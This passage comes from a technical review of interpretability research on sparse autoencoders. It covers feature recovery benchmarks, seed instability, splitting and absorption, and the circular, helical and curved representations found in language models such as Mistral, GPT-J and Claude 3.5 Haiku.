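The simplest way to know the answer is to generate the activations artificially. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, offer a large standard dataset of this kind, whose features overlap, correlate with one another and form hierarchies. Every activation is a sum of feature directions, so the linear representation hypothesis holds by construction. They treat the dataset as a minimum standard, because an SAE design that fails under these conditions is unlikely to work on a real model. SAEs trained on it also showed faults that researchers know from language models, such as good reconstruction with poor latents. Since these faults appear even when linearity holds, they are not evidence against it by themselves. Such experiments test whether training for sparsity and low error leads to the right list of features when one exists.

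Often it does not, and much depends on how many latents the SAE may use at once. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, trained SAEs on mixtures of known features while controlling how often each latent activated. Latents learned a feature reliably only if they activated about as often as the feature occurred. In their theory, for a feature with frequency $f$ in a space of $d$ dimensions, the latent's frequency $p$ should satisfy, up to logarithmic factors,

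$$f \lesssim p \lesssim \min(\sqrt f,\ d f)$$

Suppose a feature occurs in one input in 10,000. With plenty of dimensions, a latent can learn the feature while activating on from one input in 10,000 to one in 100. If the features share only 20 dimensions, the upper limit falls to one in 500.

TopK SAEs fix the number of active latents per input and leave the frequency of each latent to training. Chen and colleagues tested them on 128 features and counted a feature as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with it. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) report in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, that TopK recovered 98.4% of the features with 20 active latents and 23.4% with 50. Chen and colleagues propose Group Bias Adaptation, which assigns groups of latents different target frequencies, by default from 10%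 down to 0.01%. It recovered every feature when the targets covered the features' true frequencies, but only 3.9% of the features when they did not. The method therefore still depends on a guess about the data, though a wide range of target frequencies is easier to get right than a single number of active latents. In an earlier version of Chen and colleagues' paper (2025), every input contained exactly three features, and TopK did about as well as Group Bias Adaptation.

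An independent experiment showed the same sensitivity on a smaller scale. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), a TopK SAE recovered all 22 well-represented features with 4 active latents, about half of them with 6, and 11% with 13. Reconstruction loss fell by a factor of 34 over the same range, so choosing the number of active latents by that loss would have selected the dictionary that recovered the fewest features.

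An SAE may fail to recover the true features even with the correct settings. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) placed 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 features active per input. They gave each of four SAE designs 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost no features. BatchTopK, which shares a budget of active latents across a batch of inputs, matched only 3 of the 3,200. They then made a few features common and most of them rare, as in real text. All four designs now explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7 to 9%, almost all of them among the most common.

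This test is harsh in one respect. Random directions in 100 dimensions have a typical cosine similarity of 0.1, so 20 active features add noise of about 0.45 to the reading of a feature with a strength of about 1. In a model with 2,304 dimensions and 160 active features, the noise would be about 0.26. But TopK's near-perfect score on equally common features shows that the task was solvable. The test's features were also independent of one another, unlike real features. TopK's advantage disappeared when the team moved to a real language model.

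### Networks whose contents researchers know

In made-up data, the features are whatever the experimenter chose. A trained network can provide a more natural test if researchers know what it represents, as they do for the model trained on Othello moves. The board has 64 squares with three possible states each, which makes 192 board features, and linear probes can find 180 of them. In 2024 Robert Huben trained SAEs on the same activations, and only 9 of those 180 features had a latent that accurately detected them. Runs with different random seeds kept finding features near the centre and the corners of the board.

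This result is evidence about sparsity rather than against linearity, since linear probes had already succeeded. Every square always has some state, so about 64 board features, a third of the whole list, are present on every input. An objective that favours a few active latents does little to encourage a square-by-square description of the board. The experiment used one early SAE recipe and assumed that the features people can name are the ones the network uses. Still, someone who had only the SAE would have missed most of a representation that a linear method could read.

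A language model can also have known parts if researchers train it to be sparse from the start. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a small model of this kind on children's stories. Only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP block are active at a time, so the block's output is exactly a sum of 8 known vectors, the structure that SAEs assume. An SAE with the correct size and sparsity, trained on one block's output, found directions whose average cosine similarity to the true vectors was 0.465. A transcoder, which works from the block's input, reached 0.709. Information about the computation therefore helped to identify the parts, even though the parts fitted the SAE's assumptions perfectly. This result is relevant to whether activations are the right thing to decompose.

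### Networks that store sequences by magnitude

All of these tests rest on the assumption that features are directions. Róbert Csordás and colleagues reported a counterexample in 2024. They trained recurrent networks to read a sequence of tokens and then repeat it. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and carries forward a single activation vector, so the whole sequence has to fit into that vector. The smallest networks used the same directions for every position in the sequence and stored the tokens at different scales.

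A single number can illustrate the idea. If token A is +1, token B is −1, and each position counts for a tenth of the one before it, the sequence A, B, A is stored as 1 − 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.91. This is positive, so the first token is A. Subtracting 1 leaves −0.09, so the second token is B, and subtracting −0.1 leaves 0.01, so the third is A. The stored number is still a sum, but "B in second place" and "B in third place" have the same direction and differ only in size, so neither has a direction of its own. A linear readout cannot recover the later tokens.

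Csordás and colleagues confirmed this with interventions. They learned a scaling factor for each position and used it to replace individual tokens in the stored sequence. In the smallest networks, only interventions based on this magnitude account worked, while larger networks had linear representations. The experiment refutes the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis as a general claim about neural networks, and it shows that ordinary training can produce a magnitude-based code.

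The counterexample from recurrent networks is much weaker evidence about transformers. A transformer that has to repeat a sequence can use attention to look up each earlier token at its own position, so it need not pack the sequence into one vector. The larger recurrent networks also suggest that the magnitude code is a response to a shortage of space. But superposition is also a response to a shortage of space, and transformers are thought to have plenty of superposition. A year later, Geiger, who worked on the recurrent networks, still knew of no nonlinearly stored variable in a large language model. The counterexample is a reason to keep looking for one with methods that could find it. An SAE search cannot be relied on to find one, because it looks for separate directions, which a code of this kind does not have.

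### Random networks and random dictionaries

Where the true features are unknown, researchers can compare an SAE with a control that should do badly. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. It then scored the latents automatically. A language model explained each latent from texts that activated it, and a second step measured how well the explanation identified the tokens on which the latent was active.

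The scores distinguished trained from random networks in the smallest models, but overlapped in the largest model. A further control, which gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, scored near chance.

A plausible reason is that text is already sparse. Any given word is usually absent, and a random network can still keep different words apart. A latent that activates on "Tuesday" is easy to explain whether or not the network has learned anything about weekdays. Heap and colleagues point out that the SAE may be describing the random network correctly. The trained models did differ at deeper layers, where their latents activated on a wider variety of tokens, while latents from the random models tended to stay with one or a few. The result therefore undermines the practice of treating a readable latent as evidence of learned computation, which depends on what Smith called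 the monosemanticity assumption, but it does not show that the SAEs failed. Heap and colleagues also cite earlier work on chess in which SAEs extracted considerably more structure from trained networks than from random ones. Unlike text, chess positions do not already represent useful concepts sparsely.

Korznikov and colleagues randomised parts of the SAE and kept the language model unchanged. Their main experiments used Google's Gemma-2-2B. In one control they fixed the dictionary directions at random values and trained only the encoder. In another they trained the dictionary but fixed the encoder's directions, which determine when a latent activates, at random values. In a "soft-frozen" control they let each dictionary direction change during training but kept its cosine similarity with its random starting direction at 0.8 or above. They measured how much variance the SAE explained, how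 well the single best latent could detect a chosen concept, and whether changing latents could edit one fact (the country Paris is in) without disturbing others (the language people speak there).

| BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | Variance explained | Detecting a concept | Editing a fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen dictionary, similarity at least 0.8 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
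| Soft-frozen dictionary, similarity at least 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Random dictionary | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Explanations of latents from the soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 for accuracy, compared with 0.90 for those from the fully trained SAE. With a random encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

The closest matches to full training thus come mostly from the soft-frozen control, which is only partly random. Its cosine similarity limit of 0.8 lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees from its random start. A direction that starts at right angles to a feature can therefore reach a similarity of 0.6 with it, which may be enough to make the latent a reasonably good detector. Korznikov and colleagues partly address this with a stricter version. When directions must keep a similarity of 0.95 to their start, the most they can reach with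 such a feature is 0.31, yet the detection and editing scores fell only slightly. For detection, the completely random dictionary is the more striking control, because it nearly equalled the trained one. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will track almost any concept by chance.

Trained SAEs still did better than random dictionaries in most comparisons. Across the three layers and two model families tested, their advantage was statistically significant in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for detection and 20 of 30 for editing. Some of the ties may reflect a weak test. At layer 19 of Gemma, the trained SAE scored 0.51 on editing and the random dictionary 0.49, but the score averages success at changing the target with success at preserving everything else, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticizing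 how researchers evaluate SAEs, not passing a verdict on SAEs themselves. Their controls test whether good scores are evidence that an SAE has found real units, and for several popular scores that evidence is weaker than researchers had assumed. The controls don't test linearity or one-dimensionality.

In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) examined hundreds of SAEs and weighted each latent by its share of the total activation. The latents with the largest shares were systematically harder to interpret and more often near-duplicates of others. An SAE can therefore get a good average score from thousands of minor latents even if the latents that contribute most to the reconstruction are polysemantic.

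### The same SAE, trained again

If a network has one correct list of features and SAEs find it, two training runs should produce the same dictionary in a different order. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose tested this in 2025 by changing only the random seed, which sets the SAE's initial weights. They paired the latents from two runs one to one to maximize total similarity. For an SAE with about 131,000 latents trained on an MLP block of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the latents were shared between seeds. ReLU SAEs were more consistent than TopK SAEs, even at equal sparsity. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activation space, not a complete and universal list of the features the model uses.

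The low overlap has more than one possible explanation. The model might have a single correct list of features that is much longer than either dictionary, so that each run finds a different part of it. Or part of the activation space might have no preferred axes, in which case two runs would probably describe the same space with different axes, and neither would be wrong.

In a 2026 study of seed dependence, Gleb Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence for the second explanation. Latents that changed from run to run contributed little to reconstruction or to predicting the model's output, and they fell into groups that spanned the same low-dimensional subspaces each time. The recurring subspaces suggest that the unstable latents aren't just noise, and their instability matters less if they carry little information. But in these parts of the space, the reproducible unit is a subspace of two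 or more dimensions, whereas the features-and-circuits framing expects a single direction.

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (October 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activations with a reference trained on 500 million. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and dictionary directions both had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with those of the same reference latent.

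On Gemma-2-2B, a BatchTopK SAE shared 2.2% of its latents with the reference after training on 5 million activations and 28.9% after 50 million. For a ReLU SAE, the share rose from 28.4% to 47.3%. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at the smaller data sizes, and several other scores did not improve steadily with more data. Matched latents could also respond to different things. In one pair with middling similarity, the smaller run's latent responded to words about cancer and medical research, while its counterpart responded to mathematical expressions and code.

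The overlap may even overstate how much independent runs would agree. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the matching latents have the same position in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless the runs started from the same random weights. Korznikov and colleagues found that most dictionary directions in one of their SAEs were still close to their starting points after 10% of training, so a shared start could produce some agreement by itself.

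Ghosh and colleagues proved that, as the sample grows, an SAE trained on it converges on the same features as one trained on the full data. The proof requires, among other things, that all the best solutions to the training objective contain the same features. This condition already assumes a unique set of units, so the theorem cannot be used as evidence that one exists.

### Splitting and absorption

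Changing the size of the dictionary changes the units more systematically. "Towards Monosemanticity", Anthropic's 2023 paper on applying SAEs to a small language model, describes feature splitting. The smaller dictionary had one latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as strings of letters and digits. A larger dictionary had three: one for letters in such strings, one for digits, and one for strings that encode readable text. All of these categories are sensible, and the SAE's objective doesn't show which level of detail the network uses.

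Absorption is harder to notice. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues found SAE latents that fired on most words starting with S but not on particular ones, such as "short". Another latent, specific to "short", had taken over the information about the first letter.

The sparsity penalty explains why. Suppose the activation for "short" is $s + t$, where $s$ is the direction for "starts with S", $t$ is whatever else is special about the word, and the two are perpendicular and have length 1. As with the blue square, a single latent along $s + t$ has a lower penalty than separate latents for $s$ and $t$, and it reconstructs the activation equally well. The general latent remains in the dictionary for all the other S words, so its top examples look perfect. But it doesn't fire on "short", so a researcher who labels it "starts with S" will wrongly conclude that the model does not represent that word's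 first letter. *HiPACE* (2026) derives a formula for when this should happen, which correctly predicted where absorption appeared in artificial data with correlated features, deep hierarchies and different levels of sparsity.

Splitting is evidence against a unique set of units, since the units found depend on the dictionary's size. Absorption shows that the sparsity penalty can distort units even when a natural set exists. It also makes it risky to use an SAE to check that information is absent, because the information can be present even when the corresponding latent is inactive.

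### Neither complete nor atomic

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask, Bussmann and colleagues tested whether some dictionary size is the right one. They called a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, where atomic means that the units cannot be broken down further.

To test completeness, they inserted latents from a large SAE into a smaller one trained on the same activations, a technique they call stitching. Some of these latents reduced the reconstruction error, so they carried information that the smaller SAE lacked. Others resembled latents that the smaller SAE already had, and could replace them. The first group shows that the smaller SAE was incomplete, and the same argument applies to any SAE that a larger one can still improve.

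A bigger dictionary is therefore more complete, but its latents may be compounds. To check, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the dictionary directions of the first, treating each direction as an activation. Many directions were approximate sums of a few more general ones, and the parts often made sense. A latent for Einstein, for example, broke down into parts for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Many of the parts resembled latents from a smaller ordinary SAE. No dictionary size is obviously correct, because small dictionaries leave things out and large ones contain compounds.

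The evidence against completeness is stronger than the evidence against atomicity. The second SAE is built on the same assumptions as the first, so it will describe directions as sparse sums whether or not the model builds them that way. Related concepts tend to have similar directions, so the direction for Einstein could resemble the one for scientists even if the model always handles Einstein as a single item. To settle this, someone would have to show that later layers use the parts separately. The experiment does show that an SAE latent's direction is not evidence that the latent is a basic unit, so the burden of proof is on those who treat it as one.

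### Matryoshka SAEs and the practical reply

Matryoshka SAEs, which Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues introduced in 2025, are the most direct attempt to fix splitting and absorption. They consist of nested dictionaries, each of which must reconstruct the activation without using the latents outside it. In the version that Ghosh and colleagues trained with 16,384 latents, the smallest dictionary has 512, the next has 1,536, and so on up to the full set. This is meant to put general concepts in the small dictionaries and specific concepts in the large ones.

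The example of "short" shows how this discourages absorption. Suppose the smallest dictionary contains the latent for $s$ but nothing specific to "short". Its squared error on the word is 1 if that latent is active, because only $t$ is missing, and 2 if the latent is inactive. Training therefore favors keeping the general latent active, and the larger dictionary needs to add only $t$. On real models, Bussmann and colleagues found less absorption and better results on concept detection and removal, but slightly worse reconstruction.

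This reply rebuts the claim that absorption is unavoidable in SAEs. It does less to restore a unique set of units, because the researcher chooses the number and sizes of the nested dictionaries, and these choices determine which concepts count as general. Matryoshka SAEs were also among the designs that recovered only 7 to 9% of the features in Korznikov and colleagues' test with rare and common features. The test put them at somewhat of a disadvantage, since its features were independent and had no hierarchy to exploit, but it shows that the nested design does not help with rare features in general.

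Leask and colleagues suggest that SAEs may be useful even if they don't find canonical units, and that researchers can choose the dictionary size that suits their task. A small dictionary may be best for finding a broad topic, and a large one for finding a particular person. On this view, low overlap between seeds matters little to a researcher who needs one working detector. But anyone who wants to explain a computation, or to claim that a list of features is complete, has to show that the result holds when the seed and dictionary size change.

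## Curved and multidimensional representations found in language models

Real language models contain circles like the weekday circle used above to show what an SAE could miss. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found them in GPT-2 and two larger models in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, and showed that the larger models use them to answer questions. Researchers had known since 2022 of circles in small networks trained only on modular arithmetic, which wraps around like a clock. As far as Engels and colleagues knew, they were the first to show that a general language model computes with a circle that stands for a concept.

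### Circles for weekdays and months

Two ordinary features also span a plane, so researchers need a way to tell a genuine two-dimensional feature from a pair of one-dimensional ones. Engels and colleagues treat a feature as a function that assigns a short list of numbers to every input on which it is active. They call the feature reducible if someone can rotate and shift the coordinates so that the list splits into two parts, $a$ and $b$, that meet either of these conditions:

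- The parts are statistically independent, so $p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b)$. The latitude and longitude of a place might be an example.
- The parts are never active together. Breeds of dog, each with its own direction, might be an example.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift achieves either. If you know a point's horizontal coordinate on a circle, its vertical coordinate has at most two possible values. This is true however the axes are rotated, so the two coordinates are never independent. Most points on the circle also need both coordinates. Because real activations are noisy, Engels and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no definition with two scores. One measures how much information the two coordinates share under the rotation that makes them most independent. The other measures the largest share of active inputs that a single projection can map close to zero.

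These scores are purely statistical, so they can mistake unrelated features for a circular representation. The toy networks of 2022 stored five unrelated features at the corners of a pentagon. If only one of those features is active at a time, the activations form five points in a plane and look much like a circle of five related values. To tell these apart, a researcher has to check whether neighbouring points have similar meanings and whether the network uses the position on the circle.

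Engels and colleagues used SAEs to find their candidates. They expected the sparsity penalty to make an SAE cover an irreducible plane with many latents that point in similar directions, so they grouped latents by cosine similarity, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and looked at the resulting shapes. When they ranked 1,000 groups from GPT-2 by the two scores combined, the days of the week came 9th, the years of the twentieth century 15th and the months 28th. Days and months lay around a circle in calendar order in both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. The field's standard tool thus led to the best-known counterexample to one-dimensionality, but only after researchers analyzed latents in groups instead of one at a time.

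To find out whether models use the circles, the team asked them questions such as what day is two days from Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10 correctly, about what guessing would achieve, so a model can contain a circle without being able to do the arithmetic.

For the two larger models, Engels and colleagues fitted a plane in which the days lie on a circle, moved the activation's point in that plane to a different day, and replaced everything outside the plane with its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this intervention shifted the answer toward the new day almost as strongly as copying the whole activation from a prompt about that day. It usually worked better than copying the activation's components along the five directions of greatest variation.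 The team also moved the point to positions that match no real day, using 100 angles and various distances from the centre, and found that Mistral's top answer depended on the angle.

Editing the circle also worked in the plane that came from the SAE. At layer 8 of Mistral, edits in a plane fitted with labels put the intended answer 2.58 logits ahead of the original one (a logit is the model's raw score for a possible next token), and edits in the SAE's plane put it 2.01 ahead. When the team applied the same two planes at layer 6, the plane fitted with labels left the two answers level, while the SAE's plane put the intended answer 2.32 logits ahead.

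These edits are good evidence that the plane encodes the day of the week, but they don't show how the model does the arithmetic. Mistral would have responded the same way whether a later layer rotates the circle or reads seven directions in the plane and looks up the answer for each.

### Linearity and one-dimensionality are different claims

Chris Olah replied in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), two months after the paper first appeared. He conceded that the definition in "Toy Models of Superposition" had conflated two claims, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. In that paper, the team had also promised an appendix on multidimensional features, but they never published it.

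Olah considered mathematical linearity the deeper claim. It requires that features combine by addition, and that a feature becomes more intense as its vector gets longer. A circle in a plane can satisfy both conditions. The model adds the day's point to the rest of the activation, and moves the point outward when the day is more strongly present. The GPT-2 data fit the second condition, because the weekday group varied most along an intensity direction that set the circle's radius. Engels and colleagues agreed with the distinction. They call their features linear in that each lies within a small flat subspace, and nonlinear only in that the subspace has more than one dimension.

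Of the five assumptions, the circles refute one-dimensionality as a general rule. They are not evidence against linearity in Olah's sense. Olah pointed out that every point on the circle defines a ray with a fixed meaning, such as "Tuesday", so a linear probe for Tuesday still works. The circles do weaken the assumption of a unique set of units, because a continuous circle has infinitely many such rays and none of them is special. A list of features would have to name the plane or choose rays arbitrarily. The circles do not affect the sparsity assumption, since most text mentions no weekday.

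Smith had complained that researchers defend the linear representation hypothesis by retreating to vaguer definitions. Olah's version drops the claim that each feature is a single direction, but it can still be shown to be false. The small recurrent networks that stored a sequence at different scales violate it, because the length of a vector in those networks indicates position instead of intensity. Olah wrote that if representations in general turned out not to be mathematically linear, it would be "back to the drawing board", whereas most interpretability work could adapt to multidimensional features with little change.

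This may be too optimistic about methods that interpret latents one at a time. Researchers can keep using probes and steering vectors, but they also need a way to identify which latents belong to the same feature.

Olah suggested continuity as evidence that a set of points is one feature. If a model places "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, the space between the two days has a meaning. In a similar test on Mistral, Engels and colleagues report that activations for "very late on Monday" lay toward Tuesday along the circle, and those for "very early on Monday" lay toward Sunday. There would be no reason to expect this if the days were seven unrelated features.

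### Adding numbers on a helix

Numbers have a more complicated shape. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of them right. A frequency analysis of GPT-J's activations showed patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers, along with a direction on which numbers increase steadily. Kantamneni and Tegmark combined these, plus a cycle of 100, into a model of the activation for a number $n$:

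$$h(n) = C\,B(n), \qquad B(n) = \Big[\,n,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi n}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi n}{T}\ \text{ for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100\Big]$$

$B(n)$ is a list of nine numbers, which the matrix $C$ maps to a full activation. An ordinary helix combines one circle with a linear component. This one combines four circles with a single linear component, and the team calls it a generalised helix. Although it curves, each point on it is a weighted sum of nine fixed directions, so it lies in a flat nine-dimensional subspace.

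On this account, the models add numbers by rotating around circles, much like turning dials. To add 27 and 48 on a dial with ten positions, the model starts at 7 and turns 8 steps, ending at 5, the last digit of the answer. On a dial with 100 positions, the same sum ends at 75. Since 175 has the same position on that dial, the model needs the helix's linear component, which increases with the number, to distinguish the two. In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 copy the two numbers' helices to the last token. The MLP blocks in layers 14 to 18 produce a helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer.

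To test the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran the model on a prompt with the wrong first number, inserted various descriptions of the right number, and measured how much the logit of the right answer rose. The table shows the results for GPT-J at the best layer. The comparison with principal components (the directions along which the activations vary most) uses nine components, the same as the number of terms in the helix.

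| Task | Whole activation | Nine principal components | Helix | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add two numbers | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 | 3.09 |
| Subtract 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 | 2.93 |
| Tell odd from even | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.88 |
| Divide by 5, rounding down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 4.55 |
| Multiply by 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 | 4.84 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 | 2.98 |

The helix works well on addition and subtraction, while a helix fitted to numbers in a shuffled order does not. On the last three tasks, the helix works less well than nine principal components chosen without any theory, so the representation of numbers probably has structure that the helix leaves out.

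The evidence for the helix is stronger than the evidence that the models add by rotation. Kantamneni and Tegmark find that a helix for the sum fits the last token's activations, and they take this as compelling evidence for the dial account. But if these models store every number on a helix, the sum would end up on one however the models computed it. Kantamneni and Tegmark cite a rival account by Nikankin and colleagues, in which particular neurons carry out a collection of rules of thumb.

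### Counting characters to place a line break

The fullest account of a model computing with curves is *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published in October 2025), which explains how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku detects when a line of text is full. Much of the text that models learn from has a fixed line width, so a model has to do this to predict the next token. It receives only tokens of varying length, with no image of the line. In the paper's running example, lines hold up to 50 characters and the current one already has 42. The next word is "aluminum", which needs ten characters with its space and full stop, so the model should start a new line.

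The model first counts the characters in the current line. When the team averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the 150 averages formed a twisting curve that needs six dimensions to capture 95% of its variation. The count therefore doesn't lie along a single direction, even though a linear probe predicts it almost perfectly ($R^2$ = 0.985). Ten latents cover the curve. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters, another from about 45 to 65, and so on, with wider ranges at higher counts. Usually two are active at once, and their relative strengths give the position between them.

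The model also needs a representation of the maximum line width. At each line break, it uses a similar curve to store the width of the line that just ended.

Next, it compares the count with the width. It uses attention heads, which decide where to look by multiplying a vector from the current token with a vector from each earlier token. A simplified version with a plain circle shows why curvature helps. Let the count $i$ sit at the angle $\theta_i$ and the width $k$ at $\theta_k$. If the head's weights rotate one circle by an angle $\delta$, the product is proportional to

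$$\cos(\theta_k - \theta_i - \delta)$$

The value the head computes is largest when the width exceeds the count by a fixed number of characters. If the model represented each quantity with a single direction, the head could only compute something like $k \times i$, which keeps growing and has no peak near the end of the line. In the model, the vectors for count and width have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25 before the head's weights act on them, and close to 1 afterward for widths slightly larger than the count.

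One such head is too coarse, since the first one the team examined gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters. The model therefore adds up the outputs of several heads with different offsets, which together represent the distance to the edge clearly. In the late layers, this distance and the length of the next word vary along perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, such a boundary ranked the position that needed a line break above the one that didn't in 91% of pairs.

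Gurnee and colleagues tested the account by intervening on the model. Removing the six dimensions that represent the count had a large effect on the model's predictions only where a line break came next. In the aluminum example, replacing the values in those dimensions with the average values for a different count was enough to change whether the model broke the line. They also found strings of characters that disrupt the counting, which they compare to visual illusions.

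*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) tests a simpler shape for the same curve by fitting an idealised helix, one circle plus a straight axis, to a model's character counts. From 20 to 300 characters, the helix explained only 18% of the variation, and removing it barely affected the model's line breaks except at larger widths. This does not contradict Gurnee and colleagues, whose curve resembles a helix only in its first three dimensions, but calling the curve a helix can make it sound simpler than it is.

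The line-break study supports both sides of the argument about the framing. Gurnee and colleagues first used probes and interventions without latents, but made little progress because they were probing for the wrong quantities. They found the right ones using an attribution graph built from latents. But the graph described the mechanism as many small interactions between latents, which they call a "complexity tax". Describing the mechanism as a rotation explains all of these interactions together. However, this description took a lot of researcher time to find, and they expect the geometric approach to be difficult for concepts that nobody knows how to place along a line or curve.

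### Why the curves bend

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, offer a general theory. They define a feature as a set of values with a distance between them, such as the days of the year with the number of days separating any two. They then assume that each value has its own direction, that directions change smoothly with the value, and that for nearby values the cosine similarity depends only on the distance $d$ between them, say as $g(d^2)$. Two vectors of length 1 with cosine similarity $g$ lie a squared distance of $2 - 2g$ apart. Since $g(0) = 1$, this is about $-2g'(0)\,d^2$ when $d$ is small. Adding up small steps along a path gives

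$$\text{length along the curve} = \sqrt{-2g'(0)} \times \text{distance between the values}$$

A researcher could thus find how far apart a model represents two concepts by measuring along the curve. For dates of the year, in an OpenAI model that turns a text into a single vector, the distance along the curve and the distance between the dates had a correlation of 0.97. For the years 1900 to 1999 in GPT-2, the order along the curve was almost perfect, but recent years were too far apart. Modell and colleagues then tried a logarithmic scale that counts back from 2019, the year of GPT-2's release, and the correlation rose to 0.99. Because they chose that scale after the linear one had failed, the good fit suggests a hypothesis to test on other models more than it confirms the theory.

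The theory also suggests why a circle might not stay flat. A later layer can easily compute weighted sums of an activation's coordinates. If a quantity $z$ is represented along a straight line, those sums give only multiples of $z$, but if it is represented along a curve whose coordinates include $z$, $z^2$ and $z^3$, they can give any cubic function of $z$. Extra bends therefore let the layer compute more functions easily. Modell and colleagues looked at Mistral's weekday and month circles in three dimensions instead of two and found that they weave up and down. This is some reason for caution about treating the plane as the unit, although the interventions showed that the plane alone is enough to steer the answer.

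### What SAEs do with a curve

As the weekday calculation showed, the sparsity penalty favors covering a circle with many latents, which could use up an SAE's dictionary. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, model an SAE as dividing a fixed number of latents among features. An ordinary feature needs only one latent, while each extra latent on a curve can reduce the loss a little more. Suppose the $i$-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and the loss on a curve with $n$ latents falls as $n^{-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, adding a latent to a common curve eventually always reduces the loss more than using it for the next rare feature. In a simulation with a single such curve, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

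Michaud and colleagues do not know whether real SAEs are in this situation, since nobody has measured $\alpha$ or $\beta$ for a language model. When their artificial circles varied in radius, the SAEs soon stopped gaining from extra latents, because a latent tuned to one stretch of a circle at one radius gives the wrong strength at other radii. The weekday circle in GPT-2 also varies in radius, so at least one real curve may be harmless.

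In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues trained SAEs of five designs on one layer of Llama 3.1 8B and kept those that explained over 85% of the variance. These SAEs spread each curve over many overlapping latents, more than its number of dimensions required. This matched neither solution from the weekday calculation, a small group of latents that spans the curve or a separate latent for each piece. On the curve for years, some latents responded to the last digit, so they were active every ten years, while others tracked the decade. In tests on artificial curves, SAEs learned a small spanning group only when the number of active latents was about right.

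If a dictionary splits a curve across several latents, researchers have to group those latents to recover it. Engels and colleagues grouped them by cosine similarity. Bhalla and colleagues found that this method failed on colours, days and temperatures, while methods based on which latents tend to activate together, or tend not to, separated the three. Their comparison used only three latents for each concept, and cosine similarity did find the weekday circle. But it may have missed many other such features, and that possibility affects any estimate of how common they are.

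Bhalla and colleagues also propose that many negative findings about SAEs come from reading curves as lists of directions. Different seeds could divide the same curve differently, and pushing an activation along a single latent's direction could take it off the curve. Their proposal fits the finding by Gerasimov and colleagues that unstable latents from different runs span the same subspaces. It cannot explain all the failures, because most SAE designs recovered very few features in the artificial tests by Korznikov and colleagues, where every feature was a single direction. Absorption also occurs with single directions.

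### SAEs that allow more than one dimension

The obvious remedy is to give a latent more than one direction. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove that ordinary SAEs have to split a feature when they may use fewer latents on it at once than it has dimensions. If a feature fills a region of $d$ dimensions and the SAE may use $k$ latents for it at a time, the number of latents needed to keep the error below $\varepsilon$ grows at least as fast as

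$$(1/\varepsilon)^{(d-k)/k}$$

When a sparse autoencoder (SAE) represents a two-dimensional feature with one active latent, halving the error takes about twice as many latents. With three dimensions, it takes four times as many. An L1 sparsity penalty also favours extra directions, even when the SAE could use enough latents to avoid splitting.

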